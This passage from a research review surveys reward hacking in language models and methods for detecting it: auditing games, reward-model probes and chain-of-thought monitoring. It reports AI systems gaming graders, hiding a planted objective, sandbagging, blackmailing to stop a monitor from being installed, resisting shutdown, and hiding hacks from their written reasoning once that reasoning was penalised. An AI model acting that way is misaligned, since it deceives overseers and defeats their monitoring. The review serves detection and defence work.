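When GPT-3.5 both revised and judged the essays, its scores rose well above the human scores, although the two had been similar for the original essays. By the last revision, the human scores had fallen. Both sets of scores rose steadily only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped rising after one revision or later declined.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each essay without the earlier exchange in its context. These scores stayed close to the human ones. GPT-3.5 could therefore grade the essays fairly well, and something in the conversation caused the inflation.

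Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds the judge and the author could see, and found a clear gap between the judge's scores and people's only when both roles saw the same number. They suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. The judge might instead have given higher marks because it could see that the author had followed its advice. However, its scores were not significantly inflated when it saw three rounds and the author saw one, even though it had more history to be swayed by. The explanation remains tentative because, with only 23 starting essays, the experiment may have missed a real gap in that case.

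GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and the human scores for its later revisions were rising. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of model behavior, but its control is still useful to anyone who asks a model to improve its own writing, because a judge that sees only the final text is less likely to be influenced by the process that produced it.

This shows that repeated revision against a score can have a similar effect to training against one. It isn't reward hacking in the sense used here, because no weights changed.

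### From small tricks to wider misconduct

Padding an answer or repeating a criticism does little harm by itself, but a model that learns such tricks might also learn to behave badly elsewhere. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a dataset of more than a thousand small cheats, mostly in writing tasks, with some in simple code. Each request states how the answer will be judged, and the answer satisfies that test while defeating its purpose. The haiku of repeated nature words mentioned earlier, which *Confusion around the term reward hacking* quotes in full, comes from this dataset.

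The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B to imitate these answers. They trained control copies on ordinary answers to the same requests, to separate the effect of the cheating from that of fine-tuning itself. The models trained to cheat also cheated on new kinds of task. They preferred graders who knew less, and when asked to write a reward function for themselves, they tended to write one that gave them the maximum reward.

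GPT-4.1 went further. In unrelated conversations it sometimes fantasised about ruling as a dictator or encouraged a user to poison her husband, and it tried to avoid being shut down. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many kinds. The extent of this effect varied among the four models.

These models learned by imitating finished examples of task gaming, not by being rewarded for cheating. A policy that gradually becomes repetitive because a grader scores repetition highly never copies an answer that openly mocks the request, so it may learn something different about how to behave.

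Experiments with actual rewards have all involved code, and their results conflict. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints about how to get past them. The model learned to cheat nearly every time, and as it did, it became more likely to misbehave in other evaluations, such as one where it could blackmail someone to prevent a system for monitoring it from being installed. In runs where the model never learned to cheat, this misbehavior did not increase.

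How the instructions described cheating made a large difference. When a training prompt described it as acceptable, the model still cheated but scored about the same on the wider tests as models that had never learned to cheat. This suggests that the harm comes partly from learning to do something the model treats as forbidden. Jose and Stastny also tried to convey the same message beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as useful. The model then described reward hacking favourably, but became even more misaligned once it learned to cheat.

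In 2026, two other open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, learned a wide range of cheats in another set of coding environments without becoming misaligned in this broader way. They cheated more on new tasks, especially ones that resembled their training, but their behavior barely changed on tests of character, sabotage or cooperation with malicious users. Even telling them during training that cheating was terrible did not produce wider misconduct. They aren't immune to it, though, since both can develop it when trained to imitate bad examples.

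The difference might come from the models, the variety of cheats, how long and how well each team trained its model, or the hints, which the second experiment did not give. None of these coding experiments shows what would happen to a model rewarded only for tricks in its writing. A critic that repeats itself isn't breaking any stated rule, so wider misconduct is less likely if Jose and Stastny's result about acceptable cheating carries over.

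## Finding a hidden objective in a model that added chocolate to recipes

Many of the explanations so far came from somebody noticing weddings, farewells or goblins in a model's output and then looking for a cause, without a known answer to check the result against. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and other researchers, who didn't know what it was, tried to find it. Their answers could be checked against the objective the model had been given.

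### Fifty-two invented biases

The researchers began by inventing 52 biases that a reward model might have. In one, reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even omelette recipes. In another, they give lower scores to health advice that tells the user to see a doctor. In others, they give higher scores to film recommendations, encouragement to vote and numbers with needless decimal places.

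The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on documents that a language model had written to present the biases as facts. Next, they used imitation and reinforcement learning to teach Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases, and held back the other five as a test.

Without further training, the model would readily admit that it was aiming for a high score from the reward model, which would have made an investigation too easy. The researchers therefore trained it to hide this aim, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions. When someone asked the finished model why its sushi recipe contained chocolate, it gave a vague answer about depth of flavour.

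The researchers built this model as a model organism, meant to behave like a model that has learned its reward model's flaws and exploits them. Its behavior isn't real reward hacking, because the researchers wanted it to add chocolate.

### A general aim or a part to play

Training never rewarded the model for exploiting the five held-out biases, but the finished model exploited them too. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain this, because the five have nothing in common with the 47 except that reward models supposedly score them all highly. Anthropic concluded that the model had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believes reward models rate highly.

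Alternatively, the model may simply have learned to act like the AI described in its training documents. Those documents described all 52 biases, including the five that the later training left out. In a comment on the forum version of *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, one of the researchers also confirms that the training data explicitly discussed AIs with this objective.

Training on documents alone can change how a model behaves. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents about fictional tests of a model called PRISM-4. When told in a prompt that it was PRISM-4, Llama behaved as the documents described, although it had seen no demonstrations and received no reward.

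In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made an open copy of the chocolate model by training Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents. They then used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, in place of reinforcement learning. This greatly increased the model's exploitation of the held-out biases. When they instead trained the model to imitate only the better responses, it exploited those biases less than it had after training on the documents alone.

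The documents alone must therefore have caused some exploitation, unless the model's ordinary habits happened to match the biases. The later training added much more exploitation, but it could have done so by strengthening either a general aim or a role. The drop under imitation training may come from a flaw in the data. The researchers suspect their filter missed some responses that could have used a held-out bias but didn't, which would have taught the model not to use those biases.

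A better test uses biases that appear in none of the documents. The researchers showed the model several news articles, one of which mentioned a new preference, such as one for bullet points, and attributed it either to reward models or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. They then asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the answer followed the preference. Over Haiku's training, the gap between how often it followed preferences attributed to reward models and those attributed to others grew by 11 percentage points. Because the biases were new, the model could not have been only repeating behavior its documents described. Mentioning the preference can't explain the gap either, because both versions did so.

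That favours a general aim, though 11 points is a modest effect. The Llama copy exploited held-out biases, but its increase was small and the margins of error largely overlapped, so exploiting held-out biases is not enough to establish a general aim. A looser version of the rival reading is also still possible, because a model playing an AI that tries to please reward models would follow new biases as well.

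Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes models report behaviours they have learned, and tested it on the Llama copy. Across 100 questions, the copy reported 16 of the 52 biases with the add-on, including one held-out bias, and two without it. It never reported trying to raise its reward-model score. This fits a collection of habits slightly better than a single aim, but the add-on had learned to report one behaviour per model, so it may have been unable to express what connected dozens of them.

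Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues generated many of the copy's example responses with a prompt saying that the assistant's goal was to maximise its reward-model score. They report that the original model also imitated responses written under a system prompt. Both models therefore probably learned partly from examples in which the aim was already present. This qualifies the concern of one commenter on the forum post, who wrote that the model had come to pursue reward "without ever being instructed to maximize reward".

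### The blind audit

Four teams investigated the original model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. After some open-ended investigation, the organisers told them about one of its odd behaviours and asked for the root cause and a list of other behaviours it explained. To win, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and identify the 52 biases.

Anthropic varied what the teams could access. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* (2025) reports which teams had the model's weights and training data. A reader's notes on the paper, also titled *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, report which teams could use sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting a model's internal state.

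| Team | Weights and sample training data | Sparse autoencoders | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No, could only query the model | No | No |

Samuel Marks, a lead author of the paper, told VentureBeat that human teams spend "a few days" on such audits. The best team needed only 90 minutes of one researcher's time to find the crucial training data.

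All three winning teams succeeded by finding the small set of documents about reward-model biases. They could then get the full list by reading the documents or asking the model about such biases. Their methods differed mainly in how they found the documents.

The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder. At each token, a model's state is a long list of numbers, called activations, which rarely have a clear meaning individually. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a combination of features, each of which tends to be active on text about a recognisable subject. The team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One of these features was also active on training documents about reward-model biases, which is how the team found those documents.

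Anthropic found the crucial documents just as well by using the same sentence in an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning. The sentence and the documents both discuss AIs that behave in unintended ways. Finding the documents therefore required no special access to the model's state, although the original method had at first looked like a way to extract a secret from the model.

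The autoencoder did better than document search when the researchers started from the symptom. A search for documents similar to an omelette recipe with chocolate returns only recipes. But while the model wrote such a recipe, features about reward-model biases were active alongside the ones about cooking. By turning the bias features on and off, the researchers also showed that these features helped cause the chocolate. Anthropic had trained the autoencoder partly on the planted documents, an advantage that real audits may not have. Somewhat reassuringly, an autoencoder for the Llama copy that had never seen the documents still contained a feature that was active both on them and wherever the copy exploited a bias, though the same feature also responded to chemistry.

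Teams also questioned the model outside its usual role as the assistant. Anthropic had trained the assistant to keep the secret, but had not trained the model to do so when it wrote the user's side of a conversation. Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "totally spill the beans". According to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, this happened in 1.2 percent of samples. A prompt that made the model continue a third-person account of the assistant's strange behaviour revealed the secret in 11.4 percent.

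In a comment on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, the researcher acknowledges that the model revealed something about the biases in 2.4 percent of samples even with an empty prompt, which was more often than when it played the user. The researcher attributes this to training on the documents separately, and expects it would almost disappear if the documents were mixed into the model's original training data. After the makers of the Llama copy trained it to resist a wider range of questioning, neither role-switching method worked on it.

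### Why the fourth team failed

The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, without access to the documents or the model's activations. Anthropic had also trained the model to resist direct questions. Chatting could reveal the chocolate and many other quirks, but chocolate in sushi has no obvious connection to a film recommendation at the end of a chemistry answer. The documents listed the quirks and explained what connected them.

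Anthropic attributes the fourth team's failure to its lack of training data. That team also lacked the model's weights, so the game alone can't separate the effects of the two. But the third team won without sparse autoencoders, which suggests that the data mattered more than the weights.

The team's task was difficult but perhaps not impossible. If its access allowed the third-person prompt, 20 samples would have had about a 91 percent chance of including at least one revealing answer (1 − 0.886²⁰). The team would still have had to think of the prompt, recognise the clue and extract the other biases from a model trained to conceal them. One commenter on the forum post doubted that the team was as good as professional jailbreakers, who specialise in getting models to break their rules. Only one team was in this position, and another might have done better.

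### Automated auditors

Human auditors can play each game only once, because they then know the answer. Researchers can run a language model on the same game many times, starting afresh each time, to measure how often it succeeds and which tools help.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an automated investigator with chat, training-data search and interpretability tools solved the chocolate game in 13 percent of runs. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Four independent runs would include at least one success 43 percent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), so choosing the right answer from a larger pool was presumably difficult too. The researchers developed the investigator on this game, which may have inflated both figures.

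Those investigators could search for the planted documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether an auditor could find the chocolate model's objective without seeing any of its training data. A natural language autoencoder uses two copies of a model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Training favours descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. An auditor with these descriptions found the objective in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent when it used other interpretability tools.

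The low figure supports Anthropic's explanation of the fourth team's failure, since access to the model's internal state helped little without the data until a better tool was available. The new tool's descriptions can be wrong, though. Some mention phrases that weren't in the text the model was reading. Those errors are easy to find by checking the text, but it is harder to check whether a description has invented a motive.

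*AuditBench* replaces the single chocolate model with 56 models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it (documents about it or demonstrations of it) with two ways of training the model not to confess. An automated auditor then made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any guess was right.

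The auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with chat alone and 58.0 percent with the best tool. This tool has a second model write many varied openings, which the audited model continues as plain text, outside the chat format. With it, the auditor succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models trained on documents about themselves, probably because such a model tends to reproduce those documents when continuing text.

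Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded with 51.3 percent of the models in the easiest group and 22.2 percent in the hardest. The easiest group had learned from documents, while the hardest had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The chocolate model's training began with documents, so it may have been relatively easy to audit.

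More evidence didn't always help the auditor. One tool correctly described a model that became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the auditor mistook this for flattery. The self-reporting add-on by Shenoy and colleagues reached 59 percent on the same benchmark. They compared this with 53 percent for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report 58 percent for plain-text continuation.

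People remain useful in these audits. In a blind game described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor correctly classified three sabotaging models and two harmless ones, while the automated auditor alone identified only one saboteur. Human auditors did worse in a game described by Jordan and Joseph in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, where they had to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests. They classified one of five models correctly, and two after they were allowed to fine-tune the models. Random guessing would get two and a half right on average.

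### How planted habits differ from accidental ones

A planted habit may be easier to find than an accidental one. Researchers usually plant a habit by fine-tuning a finished model on a small dataset that is almost entirely about it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such training changes the model's activations in a way that reveals what the training was about, even when the model is processing unrelated text. Mixing ordinary data into the fine-tuning dataset weakens the effect.

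In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined how much the method of planting a habit in a model matters. They built 61 models, each with about a billion parameters and one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in any military context. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, but interpretability tools still varied greatly in how well they identified the habit. The tools often did worse when the researchers had mixed the habit into the model's original preference training, and worse still when the model had learned it by imitating another model.

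Accidental reward hacking arises during a large training run in which the model also learns many other things, so the mixed version probably resembles it more closely. However, the models were tiny, and the ranking of the other training methods varied across habits and tools.

Planting a behaviour in a model can also fail or do unintended damage. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of the smaller models released with *AuditBench* and found that only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of suitable prompts and clearly more often than an untrained model. If an auditor misses a behaviour in one of the other six, the behaviour may be barely present. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that narrowly fine-tuned models often contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly, while leading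 commercial models rarely do. *How to train your model organism* (2026) therefore proposes checking that a planted model's activations and written reasoning look natural, as well as its behaviour.

A more basic difference from accidental cases is that the chocolate model's training data contained an explanation of its behaviour. The wedding policy's training data had no document describing its sentiment classifier's unusual confidence about weddings. In the goblin investigation, where the answer was not known in advance, OpenAI found the crucial evidence by comparing reward scores. Searching the training data for documents about the fault would probably have failed in both cases, so an auditor would do better to examine the reward itself, as some detectors do.

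Something like the chocolate model's general aim may also develop by accident. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for it in training checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. They call a model reward-seeking if it adjusts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. In one example, a late checkpoint answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

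A single planted belief can't establish reward-seeking. If documents claim that graders like a certain style of code and the model starts using it, the model may have inferred that users like it too, or the documents may just have brought the style to mind. Højmark and colleagues therefore train two copies of a model on opposite claims. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers style f and the developer prefers the alternative. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. They then calculate

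grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the developer prefers f)

If the first copy uses the style in 70 percent of its answers and the second in 25 percent, the gap is 45 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the developer's preferences instead would have a negative gap. If the documents only made the style more likely by mentioning it, they would do so about equally in both copies, and the gap would be close to zero.

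In the o3 run, which included no safety training, the gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and the developer, stayed comparatively flat. As a check, the researchers measured a version of GPT-OSS 120B that another group had trained to reward hack. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

Nobody deliberately trained this tendency into o3, which makes the chocolate model's supposed aim look less artificial. But the definition covers models that seek a grader's approval for any reason, including as a means to something else, so the result doesn't show that o3 valued reward for its own sake. The main tests also concerned coding style, so it's unclear whether a model rewarded only for prose would come to follow its grader in the same way.

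## Methods for detecting reward hacking in text

When the training data don't explain a habit, a developer can look for evidence in the reward model, in the policy's responses throughout training, and in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Gold scores can show that quality is falling, but not which habit is causing the decline.

### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest test of a reward model is to take a response, change one feature without changing its quality, and score both versions. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why the two scores should match in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. They distinguish the properties that make people prefer a response from those that tend to accompany them, such as length or a flattering tone. If padding a correct maths solution raises its score, the reward model is responding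 to length, and a policy can earn extra reward by padding.

The size of the score gap matters as well as its direction. With β at 0.1, a feature that adds 0.05 to the score leads the optimal policy to multiply the ratio of text with the feature to text without it by 1.6, while a feature that adds 0.5 leads it to multiply that ratio by 148. Both biases can produce the same win rate for the padded version, so a test that reports only the win rate can't distinguish them.

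Holding quality fixed is hard in practice, since padding can make an answer tedious. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) mostly did the reverse, keeping an answer's surface the same while making its content worse. Their benchmark has 1,203 pairs, each with a sound answer and a flawed one. For the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, GPT-5-mini rewrote a sound answer to introduce one flaw while preserving its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. In one pair, a tenant with mould and unreliable heating asks how to fight an eviction. The flawed answer gives similar advice but supports it with fabricated or irrelevant legal authorities.

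Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models with between 0.6 and 20 billion parameters. The models' averages ranged from 67.5 to 84.1 percent of pairs in which they scored the sound answer higher, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some results were far below these averages. For example, when the flawed answer had dropped appropriate caveats such as "likely" and "generally", one 3-billion-parameter model preferred the sound answer only 21 percent of the time. The largest model did worse overall than one with 3 billion parameters.

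In one group of pairs, the answers differ almost only in style. The "flawed" answer restates the sound one in heavier jargon and keeps its legal conclusion. The eight models preferred the plainer version in 61 to 87 percent of these pairs. A reward model that ignored style would score the two versions about equally, so these models respond to jargon, usually by scoring it lower.

These tests can find only the biases that someone thinks to look for. A developer would probably test for length and flattery, but few would have tested for goblins. The tests can also find biases that never matter in training because the policy rarely writes the relevant pattern.

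### Editing the reward model's scoring

HARVE is also a method for removing a known flaw from a reward model. It relies on the simple last step of many reward models, which turn the prompt and response into a list of numbers, h, and then calculate the score as

r = w · h

where w is a fixed list of weights, one for each number in h. HARVE changes only w. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect pairs with one kind of flaw, and keep those in which the reward model scores the flawed answer higher.
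2. In each pair, subtract the sound answer's h from the flawed answer's h. Average the differences and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction, v.
3. Repeat this for the three or four kinds of flaw that the reward model handles worst.
4. Subtract from w the part that lies along these directions, multiplied by a strength, α.

With a single direction, the new weights are w − α(w · v)v. Suppose h has only two numbers, w is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8). Before the edit, moving h one unit along v raises the score by 2. With α at 1, the new weights are (0.8, −0.6), and the same move leaves the score unchanged. Liu and colleagues chose values of α between 1.1 and 2.5, so in their edited models, moving h in the direction of a known flaw lowers the score.

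On new pairs with the targeted kinds of flaw, the edit made the reward models prefer the sound answer more often, by an average of 21.1 percentage points according to the paper's text and about 24 according to its table. Fine-tuning the reward models on the same examples produced a smaller gain. A typical edit direction came from only nine pairs.

The edit helped much less with other kinds of flaw. According to the text, all eight models improved on these, but the table shows small declines for three and an average gain of about 1 point. Results were better on a separate benchmark, where one model gained almost 21 points and the changes for the other seven ranged from almost nothing to 6.5 points.

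The researchers also tested whether the directions captured only polish. They estimated a style direction by comparing the longest quarter of sound answers with the shortest quarter. Removing only that direction lowered performance on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average, while removing the full directions raised it by 16.7 points in the same comparison. Correcting these reward models only for length and polish would therefore have achieved very little.

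Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against an edited reward model. This is the most important missing test, because training can lead a policy to flaws that the edit left in place. Meta's predictor of hearts had also passed its checks before it was used in training.

### Outliers among the policy's responses

Other methods watch what the policy writes as training proceeds. InfoRM, which Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, developed, starts by training a special reward model. This model has to compress each response into a short internal representation before scoring it, and training maximises

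I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

Here X is the text, S is its representation, Y records which of two responses people preferred, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much information one variable gives about another. The first term favours representations that predict people's choices. The second penalises everything else the representation retains about the text, and this β sets the size of the penalty.

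The detector then compares the policy's responses with those of the model it started from. For a response with representation s, it calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

where μ is the average representation of the starting model's responses and Σ, their covariance matrix, describes how they vary. The distance counts a departure as large if the starting model's responses rarely vary in that way. Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response that is 1 above average on the first number has a D² of 1, which is ordinary. A response that is 1 above average on the second has a D² of 100. If the numbers follow bell curves, only 1 percent of the starting model's responses would exceed 9.2, so the detector flags the second response.

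The share of flagged responses should start at about 1 percent, and a sharp rise suggests that the policy has begun to hack. Miao and colleagues tested this with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and prompts from 15 datasets. When they trained policies against an ordinary reward model, the share stayed low at first and then rose abruptly. The flagged responses largely matched those that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking. By contrast, outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation were not a reliable sign of hacking.

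Some of the prompts came from datasets that the researchers had not used in training. In the main experiments, however, GPT-4 labelled responses using a list of known kinds of hack, such as excessive caution, repetition and answers that miss the question. InfoRM needs no examples of hacks, so it might also catch new kinds, but labels based on that list can't show whether it does.

A more basic problem is that InfoRM discards only features that don't help predict people's preferences, so it offers no protection when the preferences themselves are the problem. In Meta's data, farewells did help predict hearts, so a representation trained on hearts would have kept them. A habit can also go undetected if it stays within the normal range, as occasional mentions of goblins might. And a policy that improves in an unusual way could be flagged even though it isn't hacking.

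Miao and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of the distance from the reward to penalise the policy for writing outliers. The share of outliers then stayed low, but this is weak evidence that hacking stopped, since training had directly penalised the quantity being measured. GPT-4's comparisons are better evidence. On harmlessness prompts, a Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with InfoRM and the penalty won 77.1 percent of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model, and lost 4.3 percent.

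### An auditor trained against a hacker

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a detector on hacks that another model finds. One policy, the Hacker, is trained to earn high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection. A small network, the Auditor, uses the reward model's internal state for each response to estimate the probability that the response is genuine. The two are trained against each other, so the Auditor keeps receiving new examples of responses optimized to evade it.

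Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may be good, and labelling them all as hacks would mislead the Auditor. The researchers therefore give each one a suspicion score,

S = (1 − C) · G

G is the amount by which the response's reward exceeds that of the answer people preferred, divided by the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C measures whether, inside the reward model, the response differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's response 3.5, then G is 1.5. With a C of 0.9, the response looks like a better version of the preferred answer and S is only 0.15, but with a C of 0.2, the response got its high score in some other way and S is 1.2.

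After this contest, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy with the reward multiplied by Aᵞ, where A is the Auditor's probability and γ sets the severity. On 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits that the reward model scored almost equally, the Auditor's average probabilities were 0.89 and 0.21. At a γ of 2, a response with an A of 0.89 keeps 79 percent of its reward, and one with an A of 0.21 keeps 4 percent. This penalty works only when rewards are positive, because the multiplication would move a negative reward up towards zero.

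The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Sycophancy is how often the model gave in when a user disagreed with a correct answer. The lengths come from separate runs on a task with reference summaries.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 |
| Ordinary reward | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 |
| Ordinary reward with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 |
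| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 |
| Reward multiplied by the Auditor's probability | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 |

The Auditor removed nearly all of the added sycophancy with almost no loss of helpfulness. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses helped less, so the improvement didn't come only from better examples of hacks.

Beigi and colleagues tested the Auditor on kinds of hack it had not seen. They measured how often it gave a genuine response a higher probability than an exploit; guessing would score 50 percent. An Auditor trained on sycophancy and tested on excessive length, or the reverse, scored 75 to 77 percent. When one of the two hacks was cheating on code, the score was only 55 to 62 percent. When the researchers used an Auditor trained on sycophancy in training, average response length also fell from 347 to 178 tokens. The method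 therefore transfers between two hacks that consist of ordinary prose, but these results don't show that it would notice a hack as specific as writing about a wedding.

The Auditor's accuracy on familiar hacks is also uncertain. For excessive length, the paper reports that it wrongly flagged 4.4 percent of genuine responses and missed 6.8 percent of exploits. A detector with those error rates must rank a genuine response above an exploit at least 89 percent of the time (0.956 × 0.932), yet the paper reports 79 percent for the same hack. The two results presumably come from different sets of responses, and the lower one suggests that some sets are considerably harder to classify.

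The Auditor learns what "genuine" means partly from answers that people preferred. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore miss failures caused by the preference data. If people prefer flattery and nobody checks their choices against the facts, the Auditor could learn to treat flattery as genuine.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. A person or another model can read it for signs of a planned shortcut. These signs can be very direct. The model that played a prosecutor, for example, sometimes listed the forbidden tactics in its reasoning before using them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends this monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and that developers' training choices could easily weaken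 it.

An accident at Google later illustrated the warning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a set of comments on LessWrong, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

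If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of the run there were 126 at the end. Hacks that the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, even though it had risen by about a quarter.

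The penalty had this effect because a model can avoid it either by giving up the shortcut or by taking the shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning. If the shortcut still earns reward, the second option earns more reward than the first. After such training, an admission in the reasoning is still good evidence of a hack, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the model solved the task honestly.

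Google also examined a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, presumably from the grader. In that run the model kept mentioning hacks at a roughly constant rate, which supports the view that the penalty caused the silence. The affected run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

Reasoning may become less informative even if developers never penalise it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines whether models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning and whether they can control what their written reasoning contains. Both abilities make monitoring harder. Better pretraining improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they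 write. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any other current model, and nobody knew this when Google released it because no benchmark for it existed yet.

Asking a model direct questions may reveal more than reading its reasoning does. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems with a faulty grader. At intervals they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the grader would accept it, and why. About a third of the exploit recognition shown in the model's answers did not appear in its written reasoning. The answers also gave early warning, since the model could explain many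 of the exploits about 40 training steps before it began to use them regularly.

When the researchers switched to an accurate grader, hacking fell from 40 to 3 percent of solutions, but the model could still explain the exploits almost as often as before. After they restored the faulty grader, hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. All of these experiments used code that a machine ran. A similar test for prose could ask a policy which of two stories its grader would prefer and which is better, but it is an open question whether the answers would predict hacking in prose.

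### How often an alarm is right

How far a developer can trust a detector's alarm depends on how common hacks are, as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose 1 percent of texts are hacks, and a detector catches 90 percent of hacks but wrongly flags 5 percent of sound texts. In a batch of 10,000 texts, it would flag 90 of the 100 hacks and 495 of the 9,900 sound texts. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15 percent, would be right. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of hacking.

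| Hacks in 10,000 texts | Hacks caught | Sound texts flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 500 | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

Researchers often test detectors on sets in which half of the texts are hacks, as in the last row. Alarms would be far less reliable early in a training run, when hacks are rarer. In the sycophancy test, the Auditor wrongly flagged 6.8 percent of genuine responses and missed 8.6 percent of exploits. At those rates, 93 percent of its alarms would be right if half of all responses were exploits, but only 12 percent would be right if one response in 100 was.

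If 1 percent of texts are hacks, the first detector would have to flag no more than about 0.9 percent of sound texts for half of its alarms to be right. Alternatively, a developer could run a second detector on the flagged texts. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, 77 percent of the texts flagged by both would be hacks. If both detectors read the same reward model's internal state, they would probably share some mistakes, and the figure would be lower.

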